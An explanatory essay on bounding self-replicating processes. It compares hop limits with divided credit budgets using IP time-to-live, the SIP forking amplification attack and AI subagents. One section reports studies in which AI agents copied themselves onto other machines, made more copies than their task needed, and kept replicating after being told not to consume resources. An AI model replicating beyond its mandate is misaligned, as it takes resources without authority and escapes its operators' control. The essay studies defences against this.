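# Limiting self-replication: hop limits compared with budgets divided among offspring

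## Why self-copying processes need limits, and the two ways to set one

A self-copying process is one that can start new instances of itself while it runs. The new instances can do the same, so a single instance can grow into a large family whose size nobody chose. One way to limit this growth is to give each instance a number that shrinks as the family grows. There are two natural rules for shrinking the number, and they limit different things.

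A chain letter is a familiar self-copying process. Each recipient is asked to send it to five friends, so mailboxes fill up even though no one sends more than five letters. Computer programs can copy themselves with no person involved. On Unix-like systems, a running program can create a copy of itself, and the copy can create another. A program that does nothing else, called a fork bomb, soon leaves an unprotected machine unable to start any new programs.

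A newer case is the AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out tasks. Some agents have a tool for starting other agents. *Subagents*, OpenAI's manual page for helper agents in its coding tool Codex, gives the example of a code review that checks six points, including security and test flakiness. The user asks for one agent per point, and Codex starts six, waits for all of them and summarises the results. The review uses more tokens (the units of text in which AI companies meter use) than a single agent would, because each helper does its own model and tool work.

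Copying is useful here, but it needs a limit because every copy uses somebody's money, memory or attention, and a copy that starts two more has no information about how many the copies on other branches are starting.

### A family of seven

A *copy* here is one running instance of a process that can start further instances of itself. Copies need not be identical. A helper in Codex still counts as a copy if the user gives it its own instructions or a different model. The first copy is the *root*. In the tree below, the root A starts two children, B and C, and each of those starts two children of its own.

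```
depth 0              A
                   /   \
depth 1           B     C
                 / \   / \
depth 2         D   E F   G
```

The *depth* of a copy is the number of generations between it and the root. A has depth 0, its children have depth 1 and its grandchildren depth 2. OpenAI also counts the root session as depth 0. The *branching factor*, written b, is the number of children each copy makes. Here b is 2 for every copy that reproduces.

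Two ways of counting the family are easy to confuse. *Total births* are all the copies ever made from the root, whether or not they are still running. The tree has six births, because no process in the family made A. *Living copies* are the ones running at a given moment. Suppose A ends as soon as it has started B and C, and D finishes early, after the other three grandchildren have started. Five copies are then living, but total births are still six and can never fall.

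The Codex code review also makes a family of seven with six births, but in a different shape. One root has all six children, so b is 6 and the maximum depth is 1. Any rule for limiting copies has to work for both shapes.

### Two rules for passing on a number

Under the first rule, each copy carries a number called a *hop limit*. Each child receives its parent's number minus one, and a copy with zero may not reproduce. If A has a hop limit of 2, its children B and C each receive 1, and its grandchildren D, E, F and G each receive 0, so the family stops at depth 2. But the rule doesn't limit how many children a copy may have. A could have had fifty children, each with a hop limit of 1, and each of those could have had fifty more. In general, if each copy has b children and the root has a hop limit of h, the youngest generation can have b to the power h members.

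The second rule, a *divided budget*, gives the root a finite number of *credits*, each permitting one birth. A parent must divide its remaining credits among itself and its children, so the total never rises. Suppose A starts with six credits. It uses one to create B and one to create C, then gives each of them two of the remaining four. B uses its two to create D and E, C uses its two to create F and G, and no credits remain. A could instead have used all six on its own children, which is the pattern in the Codex review. However the credits are divided, A can have at most six descendants, because credits can be transferred or lost but not added.

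| Copy | Depth | Hop limit received | Credits received | Credits spent on births | Credits passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D, E, F, G | 2 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of numbers produce the same tree, but the rules differ in what A has left after it starts B. Under a hop limit, each process keeps its own limit and gives every copy a limit one lower, so A still holds 2 and can start any number of further copies with a limit of 1. Under a divided budget, the credits A gives to B are subtracted from A's own, which leaves A fewer to give to other copies.

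Under both rules, each copy can check its own number to determine whether it may reproduce, without contacting other copies or a central coordinator. This helps when the copies run on many machines, or when the connection between them is slow or broken.

### Where "time-to-live" comes from

Engineers often call a hop limit a time-to-live, or TTL, although it counts steps rather than seconds. The name comes from the Internet Protocol, the rules by which computers pass packets of data from one network to the next. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) gave every packet an eight-bit field called Time to Live. The sender sets the value, each machine that processes the packet reduces it, and the packet must be destroyed when it reaches zero. Postel measured the field in seconds but required each machine to subtract at least one, even if it handled the packet in less than a second, so the value was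 an upper bound on how long a packet could survive. The largest value eight bits allow is 255, which limits a packet to a little over four minutes or 255 machines, whichever it reaches first.

Routers, the machines that forward packets between networks, usually need much less than a second per packet, which made the time-to-live field "effectively a hop count limit" (Baker, 1995, *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*). The hop count was vital because it stopped packets caught in a routing loop from circling forever and overwhelming the network. The time limit also mattered, because TCP, the protocol that turns loose packets into a reliable stream, relied on stale packets disappearing. Router makers argued, however, that timing packets was difficult, that most routers did not do it, and that nobody had documented a case of harm. Baker was not much reassured by the lack of documented harm,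 since such faults would be rare and hard to reproduce, but reluctantly made the time function optional.

Version 6 of the protocol renamed the field Hop Limit to match how it was used in practice. The RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (2017) explains that version 6 does not require machines to enforce a maximum packet lifetime, and that very few version 4 machines, if any, had done so. A protocol that depends on old packets being discarded ought to have its own way of detecting them.

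A packet is easier to limit than a self-copying program because a router normally sends each packet on to only one other router, so b is 1 and the family tree is a straight line. A limit on depth is then also a limit on the total, and it matters which of the two the number was meant to limit only when the process branches. A packet is also finished when its number reaches zero, whereas a copy with a hop limit of zero is no longer allowed to reproduce but may keep running indefinitely.

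An expiry date, unlike a hop limit, is a clock time after which a copy must stop. A root with a hop limit of 2 and no expiry date may have grandchildren still running next year. If the root instead has no hop limit and an expiry date ten minutes away, and every copy starts one more each minute, there will be 1,024 copies when the time runs out.

### Why the question is live for AI

Tools that let agents start other agents are now ordinary products. Current releases of Codex enable helper agents by default, though Codex starts them only when a user explicitly asks. Its settings cap how deeply helpers may nest and how many may be open at once. These helpers are copies in the sense used here, but they stay inside the product that launched them.

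Researchers who study *self-replication* mean something more drastic. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), on other machines without human supervision. The kind of copying doesn't affect how copies are counted, but it matters a great deal for enforcing a limit, because a helper inside a product has an operator who can refuse to start it, while a replica on somebody else's machine may have none.

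Evidence that models can replicate themselves has built up quickly, all of it from tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the component skills with a benchmark called RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of its 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought real-world success unlikely then, because the models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping access to a machine after gaining it. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in full, or that it would try to unprompted.

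A newer result covers the whole process in a test network. Palisade Research, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, and that a successful replica could make further copies. But Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen, an openly available model. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, that is not a replica of the agent itself. Qwen models did copy their own weights, one in 33% of attempts and another in between 6% and 19%.

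Palisade also built a simulator that chains such copies together. In it, Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. This is not a forecast, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines to move to, but it does show that the success rate per attempt is a poor guide to the eventual number of copies.

Whether a model would copy itself without being told to is a separate question from whether it can. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues address this question, and they bear more directly on limits because they counted the copies. Agents were asked to keep an online service healthy and were not told to replicate, although starting more replicas was a legitimate way to do the job. Over half of the 21 models evaluated scored above the researchers' threshold for risk of uncontrolled replication. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated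 in all ten trials, but Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 new copies in total and never exceeded what the task required, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded it every time. I think this is better described as making more copies than needed than as escape, but a cap on the number of copies is meant to prevent exactly that excess.

The same researchers then tried the simplest limit, telling the agents not to consume the cluster's resources. This instruction deliberately conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether. Qwen3-32B, run without its reasoning mode, still replicated in 90% of trials and made more copies than necessary in 70%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well comply better. Still, the difference between these two is a reason to want a limit that does not depend on how a model handles conflicting instructions.

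A number carried by each copy could serve as such a limit if it is enforced. A hop limit fails if a child can receive a higher number than the rule allows, and a divided budget fails if two copies can spend the same credit. Even if every copy follows the rule, capping one quantity may leave another free to grow. These quantities include the number of generations, births, living copies and machines reached, as well as work and running time. A comparison of the two schemes therefore needs to establish which of these quantities each one bounds, and under what assumptions.

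## What a hop limit bounds and what it leaves open

Under a hop limit, a family's maximum size depends on how many children each copy makes. The root holds a whole number h. Any copy holding a number k above zero may start children that each receive k − 1, and the parent's k stays the same.

The root's children therefore hold h − 1, its grandchildren hold h − 2, and a copy at depth d holds h − d. A copy at depth h holds zero, so no copy can exist at depth h + 1. This argument follows only the line of ancestors from the root to one copy, so it holds however many siblings the copy has and does not limit their number.

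### Counting the family

Suppose that every copy with permission to reproduce makes exactly b children. The root is alone in generation 0, and each later generation is b times as large as the one before. Generation 1 has b members, generation 2 has b², and generation h, the last, has b^h. The whole family, which we can call T, is the sum of the generations:

T = 1 + b + b² + … + b^h

Multiplying both sides by b raises every power by one:

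bT = b + b² + … + b^h + b^(h+1)

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one removes all the terms they share and leaves bT − T = b^(h+1) − 1. Dividing by b − 1 gives

T = (b^(h+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

for any b greater than 1. If b is exactly 1, the family is a straight line of h + 1 copies. Total births are T − 1. With b = 2 and h = 2, the formula gives (8 − 1) / 1 = 7, which matches the family of seven drawn earlier.

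The table gives the size of the last generation, followed by the whole family including the root.

| Children per copy | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 2 | 32 of 63 | 1,024 of 2,047 | 1,048,576 of 2,097,151 |
| b = 3 | 243 of 364 | 59,049 of 88,573 | about 3.5 billion of 5.2 billion |
| b = 10 | 100,000 of 111,111 | 10 billion of 11.1 billion | 10^20 of about 1.1 × 10^20 |

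Raising h by one multiplies the size of the last generation by b, so how much a slightly generous limit enlarges the family depends on b, which the limit doesn't control. At h = 20, going from two children per copy to ten makes the family about 50 trillion times larger.

The last generation also makes up most of the family, about half when b is 2 and nine tenths when b is 10. These copies have no hops left and cannot reproduce, but they can all run at once. Ending each parent as soon as its children have started would therefore do little to reduce the peak number of living copies.

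### When family sizes vary

Real copies rarely all make the same number of children. Suppose the number varies at random and independently from copy to copy, with an average of m. A generation with Z members then produces m × Z children on average. Applying this repeatedly from the root gives generation h an expected size of m^h. Replacing b with m in the formula for the total gives the expected total.

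If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average (m < 1), the expected total stays below 1 / (1 − m) for any hop limit h. With m = 0.8, that bound is five copies, so the hop limit is hardly needed. If m is above 1, the expected total grows exponentially until the hop limit stops it.

The expected size of a generation can differ greatly from its size in any one family. If each copy has a three-in-four chance of making no children and a one-in-four chance of making eight, m is 2 and the expected size of generation 10 is 1,024. But about 79% of such families have died out by then, and those that survive average about 4,800 members in that generation. An operator who had seen a few of these families die out would have a poor idea of how large the next one might grow.

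Normal human cells have something very like a hop limit. Leonard Hayflick recalled in *A Brief History of the Mortality and Immortality of Cultured Cells* (1998) that his cultures stopped dividing after about fifty doublings, and that cells frozen partway resumed the count after thawing. When a cell divides, both daughters inherit the full remaining count instead of sharing it. Hayflick's 1965 paper, quoted in BioNumbers' *Hayflick's limit*, gives every cell able to found a colony the same potential of 50 doublings, plus or minus 10. *Quantifying replicative senescence as a tumor suppressor pathway* (Rodriguez-Brenes, Wodarz and Komarova, 2015) models a cell with ρ divisions left as producing two cells with ρ − 1 each, a simplification because real sister cells can differ. One founder with fifty divisions can therefore give rise to 2^50 cells, about 1.1 × 10^15, or roughly a thousand times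 the number at which several cancers can become lethal. (Hayflick put the yield of fifty doublings at twenty million metric tons. That must refer to a culture started from many cells, since otherwise each cell would weigh about 18 milligrams.) Cell death keeps most such growths small because fewer daughters survive to divide again. In the 2015 model, even a founder with 60 divisions is not expected to produce a tumour of the size doctors commonly detect, about 10^9 cells, unless cells divide at least 2.6 times as fast as they die.

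### Without a cap on children there is no bound at all

All of these figures take b or m as given, and a hop limit sets neither. Under h = 1, the smallest limit that permits any reproduction, the root may make ten children or ten million, as long as each holds zero. It can exceed any proposed population ceiling this way without breaking the rule. A hop limit alone therefore puts no finite bound on total births or on living copies.

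With a separate cap of b children per copy, the family can be no larger than T. But the cap has to count every child a copy ever makes. If it counts only the children currently running, a parent can replace each child that ends and keep making new ones for as long as it runs. Codex's cap on open helpers instead limits the number of living copies directly.

In practice, b always has some limit other than the hop limit, such as the speed of the machine, the size of the task or the number of addresses a message can go to. The danger is that someone who wants b to be large may control that other limit.

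### One call, 2^71 − 1 requests

This problem arose in internet telephony with a hop limit already in place. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls over the internet. The caller's device sends a request called an INVITE, and servers called proxies pass it on towards the person being called. A proxy can *fork* a request, forwarding it to several destinations, because that person may have both a desk phone and a mobile. Each forwarded request counts as a copy here, because the next proxy may fork it again.

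SIP's hop limit is a field named Max-Forwards. If it reaches zero before the request arrives, the sender gets the error reply "Too Many Hops". The standard recommends a starting value of 70. A contributor to a bug report for the telephone software Asterisk (2005) quoted the designers' reason, which was to choose a number large enough that no SIP network would drop a request for running out of hops.

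The standards document RFC 5393, by Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, describes how an attacker could exploit forking with perfectly valid requests. In the simplest version the attacker has two accounts, a and b, on each of two servers, P1 and P2. Users normally register the devices on which they want to receive calls. The attacker registers the accounts on the other server instead:

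```
a@P1  forwards to  a@P2 and b@P2
b@P1  forwards to  a@P2 and b@P2
a@P2  forwards to  a@P1 and b@P1
b@P2  forwards to  a@P1 and b@P1
```

The attacker then places one call to a@P1. P1 turns it into two requests for P2, and P2 turns those into four for P1. Every address leads only to more addresses, so no phone rings and the doubling continues until Max-Forwards runs out. With b = 2 and h = 70, the formula gives 2^71 − 1 requests, about 2.4 × 10^21, from four registrations and one call.

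Two servers would have to handle all of this traffic, and near the end they would be tracking at least 2^70 unfinished requests at once. The total could go higher, because requests that stay unfinished for too long set off timeouts and cancellations, which travel through the same tree.

The attack may need only one account on one server, rather than four accounts. The attacker registers the account to forward to itself twice, adding a different meaningless label to each destination. A server following the standard treats the labelled destinations as different when it stores them, but removes the labels when it looks up where to forward a request, so both requests return to the same account and fork again. The attacker could also add another destination at every fork, pointing at a victim who doesn't need to be using SIP.

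### What happened in the test

Developers tried a version of the attack at SIPit 17, an event where they connect their products to see whether they work together. *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)* (Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks, 2005) reports that the test began with six proxies forwarding to one another, and two dropped out within minutes. Two of the others processed the requests as expected, and two occasionally exited and restarted. Restarting didn't help, because a proxy that still had its registrations went straight back to forwarding. Sparks and colleagues concluded that stopping such an attack on the open internet might require coordination among all the affected machines, whereas the main attraction of a hop limit is that each machine can apply it alone.

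All of the proxies in the test reduced Max-Forwards to 20, although no specification seemed to require it, and Lawrence and colleagues attributed this to folklore. The developers let the test run for several hours and extrapolated that the scenario would finish in just under 10 days. Heavy test instrumentation slowed the proxies, so deployed systems might have been quicker.

For the recommended limit of 70 hops, the 2008 document gives an estimate of 3 trillion years for the test proxies, but the figure should be about 31 trillion. The test proxies would need about ten days for 20 hops, and 50 more doublings multiply that time by 2^50. Lawrence and colleagues had first imagined a system ten times as fast, which would need about a day for 20 hops, and the 3 trillion figure is correct for that system. Both calculations assume that requests only double at each hop. If the proxies were each forwarding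 to more than two others, as the description of the test suggests, the true multiplier would be larger.

This doesn't change the practical conclusion, since the servers would run out of memory long before the process reached its limit of 70 generations. But it does show that a hop limit's guarantee of an end offers little reassurance, because people may no longer be around by then.

### Catching loops

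The simple attack sends requests back to addresses they have already visited, so a proxy that can recognise a repeat can stop it. Each proxy adds an entry to a list in the SIP request's header before forwarding it, so the request carries a record of its route. Sparks and colleagues specified that a forking proxy should include in its entry a fingerprint of the information that determines where the request goes next, chiefly the address it is meant for.

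When a request arrives, the proxy looks through the list for its own earlier entries, recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the request has already passed through this proxy on its way to the same address, and the proxy rejects it. If they differ, the request has returned on its way to a different address. That can happen legitimately when one address forwards to another on the same server, so the proxy lets the request continue.

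If both servers do this, the four-address attack produces 14 messages (2 + 4 + 4 + 4). The call to a@P1 becomes two requests, one for each address at P2. Those become four, two for a@P1 and two for b@P1. P1 rejects the pair for a@P1 because the call began there, and forks the pair for b@P1 into four. Two of these four return to an address at P2 that they have already visited, so P2 rejects them. The other two each reach their last unvisited address and together fork into four final requests, all of them repeats.

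The check takes little work by comparison. If a request crosses n proxies and each one reads the entries left so far, they make at most n(n + 1) / 2 readings in total, or 2,485 for 70 proxies. The 2008 document therefore requires any proxy that forks a request to make sure the request isn't looping, and recommends this method. A proxy that forwards to only one place may skip the check. In that case b is 1, and Max-Forwards limits the number of messages as its designers intended.

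Loop detection works so well here because there are only four addresses. A route with no repeats can visit each address only once, so it ends long before Max-Forwards reaches zero. An attacker with more addresses can create both longer routes and wider forks.

Suppose the attacker controls N addresses, each of which forwards to all N, including itself. A request that starts at one address can visit the other N − 1 in any order before it has to repeat one, so there are (N − 1)! complete routes (4!, or 4 factorial, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). At the end of each route, the last address sends N more requests, all of which the proxies reject as loops. These final requests number N × (N − 1)!, or N!. Including the earlier requests brings the total to about 2.7 times N! once N is more than a few.

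| Addresses (N) | N! | Requests forwarded despite loop detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 64 |
| 6 | 720 | 1,956 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 109,600 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,864,100 |

With ten addresses, no request travels more than ten hops, so a Max-Forwards value of 70 never stops one, and neither would the value of 20 used in the test. With twenty addresses, a limit of 20 would still allow about 6.6 × 10^18 requests. Sparks and colleagues thought it quite feasible to acquire enough addresses, because some services require only an email address to open an account.

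The check fails against this version of the attack for much the same reason that the hop limit does. A proxy reads the history of one request, which lists that request's ancestors but not its siblings. Thousands of requests can visit the same ten addresses in thousands of different orders without any of them repeating itself.

Loop detection also depends on the call's history being preserved. Some telephone equipment, known as a back-to-back user agent, ends the incoming call and places a new one, often hiding the details of the first. If two such devices lie on a loop and both remove the history, neither can detect the loop. Kaplan and Pascual (2014), in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)*, called the hop limit the "last defense" against unbounded loops and wanted these devices at least to copy Max-Forwards into the new call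 and lower it. A device that instead starts each new call at 70 also removes the bound on generations, even if no one intended that.

In a formal study, *Model-Checking DoS Amplification for VoIP Session Initiation*, Shankesi, AlTurki and colleagues used software to search a model of SIP for amplification attacks. They found the known attacks automatically and confirmed that the proposed fixes achieved their aims, but those aims were limited. Sparks and colleagues added a second field, Max-Breadth, to restrict how many branches can be active at once, but acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could still cause a very large number of messages over a longer period.

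### Why not just lower the limit?

The size of the attack grows exponentially with Max-Forwards, so lowering the starting value would shrink it. Sparks and colleagues rejected this remedy because it would also severely limit how far requests could travel, perhaps to the point where existing networks began to fail.

Their own evidence for this is mixed. In the 2005 draft, Lawrence and colleagues remarked that when a request ran out of hops, the usual cause was incorrect routing, often a loop, and rarely the distance to the destination. Every proxy in the test already used a limit of 20, which suggests that the developers did not expect legitimate calls to need 70 hops. Many networks could probably have used a lower limit.

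But a limit of 20 is far too high. Even in the mildest version of the attack, with two destinations per address and no loop detection, it allows about two million requests from a single call. Keeping the family under 1,000 would require a limit of 8. If the attacker registers ten destinations per address, the limit has to be 2, and with a thousand destinations even a limit of 1 is too high. The attacker chooses b, the number of destinations per address, after the hop limit h has been set. At limits this low, the objection about reach becomes much more convincing, because an ordinary call may need to pass through several proxies.

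Other proposals targeted b or the attacker. Abolishing forking would have fixed b at 1, but this seemed too extreme a change to the system. Restricting the destinations an address could forward to would have prevented the attacker's registrations, but the mechanisms weren't ready. Relying on lawsuits was a problem because the servers might fail so badly that they lost the records, an innocent person might make the call that set off the flood, and somebody might create the whole arrangement by accident.

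The problem with a smaller limit isn't specific to telephones. Lawrence and colleagues observed that in most networks where a call passes through several proxies, only one or two of them fork it. Suppose a legitimate call crosses ten proxies and splits in two at two of them. It produces the most requests, 39 counting the original, if the first two proxies fork it. The call needs a hop limit of 10 to get through, but because a hop limit bounds only the length of each path, the same limit also permits a family of 2,047 requests if every proxy forks in two, or 88,573 if every proxy forks in three.

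## How a divided budget caps the number of births

A divided budget would limit the ten-proxy call by counting requests instead of hops. If the first two proxies fork the call, it needs 38 births: two at the first proxy and four at each of the nine later stages. Suppose the caller's request starts with 38 credits, each birth uses one, and every proxy divides the remaining credits equally among the requests it sends on. The call then reaches its destinations and uses its last credits at the tenth proxy. An attacker with a thousand destinations registered at every address could still produce at most 38 births with the same credits.

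### The rule and its proof

The root starts with B credits, where B is a whole number. A copy that holds k credits may make a child if k is at least 1. The birth destroys one credit, leaving k − 1. The parent gives the child c of these, anywhere from none to all, and keeps the other k − 1 − c. A parent may also hand over more credits later, provided it subtracts them from its own holding.

Let H be the number of credits that all copies hold together, and N the number of births so far. A copy that has ended still counts towards H with whatever it held at the end, even though nobody can use those credits any more. The claim is that at every moment

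H + N = B

The proof is by induction on the events in the family's history. At the start, the root holds the whole budget and no births have occurred, so H = B and N = 0. Suppose the equation holds just before some event.

- If the event is a birth, the parent's k credits become k − 1 − c with the parent and c with the child, or k − 1 altogether. H falls by one and N rises by one, so their sum stays the same.
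- If a copy hands credits to another, one holding falls by as much as the other rises. Neither H nor N changes.
- If a copy ends, neither H nor N changes.

The equation therefore holds after every event. Since H can't be negative, the number of births, N, can never exceed B, so at most B + 1 copies can ever exist, including the root.

This argument doesn't depend on the branching factor b or on the order and timing of births. If two copies on different machines reproduce at the same time, each birth changes only the holdings of one parent and its child, so counting either birth first gives the same result. The budget also limits depth to B, because every generation needs at least one birth.

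The equation must hold after every event, not only when a parent first hands out its credits. Zhu and Wang (2026) make this point in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* about AI agents that pass spending limits to one another. A single check that the children's shares fit within the parent's budget does not rule out later problems, such as a child spending a share that its parent has taken back.

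The cap can also be proved by working up the family tree instead of forwards in time. The claim is that every copy has at most as many descendants as the credits it received. This is true of a copy with no children. Any other copy's descendants are its children plus all of their descendants. If the claim holds for each child, the parent's descendants number at most its children plus the credits it passed on to them, and the rule keeps that sum within the credits the parent received.

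*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) applies this second method to agents that write software, with budgets for tokens, calls, running time and three other quantities. The parent's own use is easy to leave out. The paper's appendix starts with a rule that only the children's budgets must fit within the parent's. Under that rule, the family could exceed the budget by whatever the parent itself uses, so the appendix adds the parent's use to the rule. The worked example doesn't seem to leave room for that use, because the three children together receive 30 iterations and 100 calls, which is the root's entire allowance of both, and the root has none left for coordinating them.

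A divided budget caps the number of births only if the parent uses up credits to start each child. If starting a child used no credits, a root with seven credits could give all seven to its child, which could give all seven to its own child, and so on forever. The number of births would have no limit, even though the total number of credits would never rise above seven.

### Seven credits in two families

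Suppose B is 7 and the copies are numbered in order of birth, with the root as copy 0. In the first family, each copy makes one child and gives it all the remaining budget. The table shows each copy's budget after each birth, with a dash for copies that don't exist yet.

| Births (N) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Held (H) | H + N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
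| 0 | 7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | – | – | – | – | – | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | – | – | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | – | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – | – | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In the second family, a parent spends one credit on the birth and splits the rest equally with its child. The root starts with seven credits, spends one, gives three to copy 1 and keeps three. It then spends another, gives one to copy 2 and keeps one. Copy 1 does the same when it makes copy 3. The root and copies 1, 2 and 3 now have one credit each, and each spends it on one more child.

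| Births (N) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Held (H) | H + N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 2 | 7 |
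| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The resulting tree is much bushier than the chain:

```
depth 0              0
                /    |    \
depth 1        1     2     4
              / \    |
depth 2      3   5   6
             |
depth 3      7
```

Both families stop at seven births and eight copies, although the chain reaches depth 7 and the bushy tree only depth 3. Any other tree with at most seven births is also possible if each child receives one credit for every descendant it will have. A parent rarely knows that number in advance, so in practice the rule for dividing credits affects which trees grow, though no such rule can raise the cap.

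### Keeping a credit instead of spending it

In a second form of the scheme, births don't destroy credits. Suppose the root starts with S credits. A copy with at least two credits may make a child, but it must give the child at least one and keep at least one itself.

The credits held by all copies always add up to S, the root's starting budget. Every copy holds at least one credit, so there can be at most S copies. One of them is the root, so there can be at most S − 1 births in total.

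Eight credits under this rule allow the same births as seven under the first. In the bushy family, the root would start with eight credits and split them into four and four, those would split into twos, and the family would end with eight copies holding one credit each. For any family, subtracting one from every holding under this rule gives exactly the holdings under the first, because the credit a copy has to keep is the one its parent would otherwise have destroyed.

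The two forms are no longer equivalent once copies end, because a spent credit is gone but a kept credit still exists after its holder ends, and a system could give it to another copy. The cap on total copies holds only if credits are not reassigned this way. If they are, the stock limits how many copies hold credits at one time, and total births can keep rising.

### Conservation, non-increase and attenuation

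Much recent work on agent budgets claims "conservation", but not always in the same sense. Strictly, *conservation* means that after every event, the credits in all possible places still add up to the amount issued. *Non-increase* is weaker, since credits may disappear as long as none appear. *Attenuation* applies to one parent and one child at a time, and means that the child receives no more than its parent held.

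Zhu and Wang use the strict sense. Their accounts put every credit in one of six categories: available, in transit between two agents, reserved for an action, uncertain because the action may or may not have happened, used, or forfeited. The six categories always add up to the amount issued. Counting forfeited credits doesn't affect safety, but it lets an auditor see how much of the budget has become unusable.

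By contrast, *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines conservation to mean that agents' total consumption cannot exceed the system's budget, whether they work in sequence, in parallel or in a hierarchy. This is an upper limit, so it would still hold if half the budget vanished. The conservation theorem of Talluri and colleagues is also an inequality.

If every birth uses up a credit, and H + N starts at B and never rises, N can't exceed B even when credits are lost. Suppose copy 1 in the bushy family crashes as soon as it starts, and the accounts drop its three credits. H + N falls from 7 to 4, and the family ends with four births. This is within the cap of 7, though the loss may ruin the task.

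In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) deliberately chose non-increase for a software library that limits what agents spend on language models. The library is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same value twice. Splitting a budget uses up the original value and produces two new ones that add up to it, so a program that spends the original afterwards won't compile. Khan could have required programs to use every budget exactly once, but an agent that stops early because of an error ought to be able to abandon what it has left. The paper therefore claims "non-duplication, not value-conservation", and its proof relies on no operation raising the total of the live budgets.

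Unlike a divided budget, attenuation does not cap births at any useful number. Suppose the root holds 7 credits and gives 6 to each of two children, each child gives 5 to each of its own two children, and so on. Every child has less than its parent, but the parent keeps all its credits when it gives some to a child.

| Depth | Copies | Credits each receives | Credits in the generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
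| 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 0 | 0 |

Seven credits have produced 254 births. The numbers in the third column are a hop limit, which is attenuation with a reduction of exactly one per generation. Attenuation also allows a child to receive as much as its parent held, and in that case the doubling can continue indefinitely.

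A parent can copy a permission to each child without a problem if using the permission doesn't exhaust it. For example, two children can both read a folder without leaving less for each other. Zhu and Wang point out that a parent can also copy a permission to spend to two children without widening it, but both children may then try to spend the last dollar.

*L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that applies different rules to permissions and to fuel, its name for a consumable budget. A child's permissions must lie within its parent's, while its fuel is deducted from what the parent has left. The runtime refuses any request to start a child that exceeds either limit. However, its bound on fuel covers only one batch of loans at a time, which is weaker than a bound that holds after every event.

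### Four assumptions

The cap on births depends on four assumptions about how the system handles credits.

Credits have to be indivisible. If a copy could spend half of its remaining credit on each birth, it could spend half a credit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the births would never end. With whole credits, each birth uses at least one. Zhu and Wang count money in cents and actions in whole events for this reason, and Khan's library uses whole units of a thousandth of a cent.

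When credits are whole numbers, rounding can let births exceed the budget. Suppose a program splits an odd remainder in half and rounds both halves up. A root with four credits pays one for a birth and has three left, which become two for itself and two for its child. Each of them pays one and splits its last credit into two halves, which both round up to one. There are now four copies with one credit each, and they produce four more births, for a total of seven from a budget of four. A safe program calculates the child's share first and leaves the parent the rest.

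Credits must also have only one source. Khan's compiler checks stop a program from duplicating a budget, but not from calling the function that creates new ones, so the library restricts that function to a short list of approved callers. Even when the function works as intended, the cap applies to each root separately. *FactGate* (2026), which describes a gateway that limits how much data a family of agents can obtain, acknowledges that the total is conserved only within one root's family and that a second root for the same user has an independent ledger. A user who starts ten roots with seven credits each allows up to seventy births.

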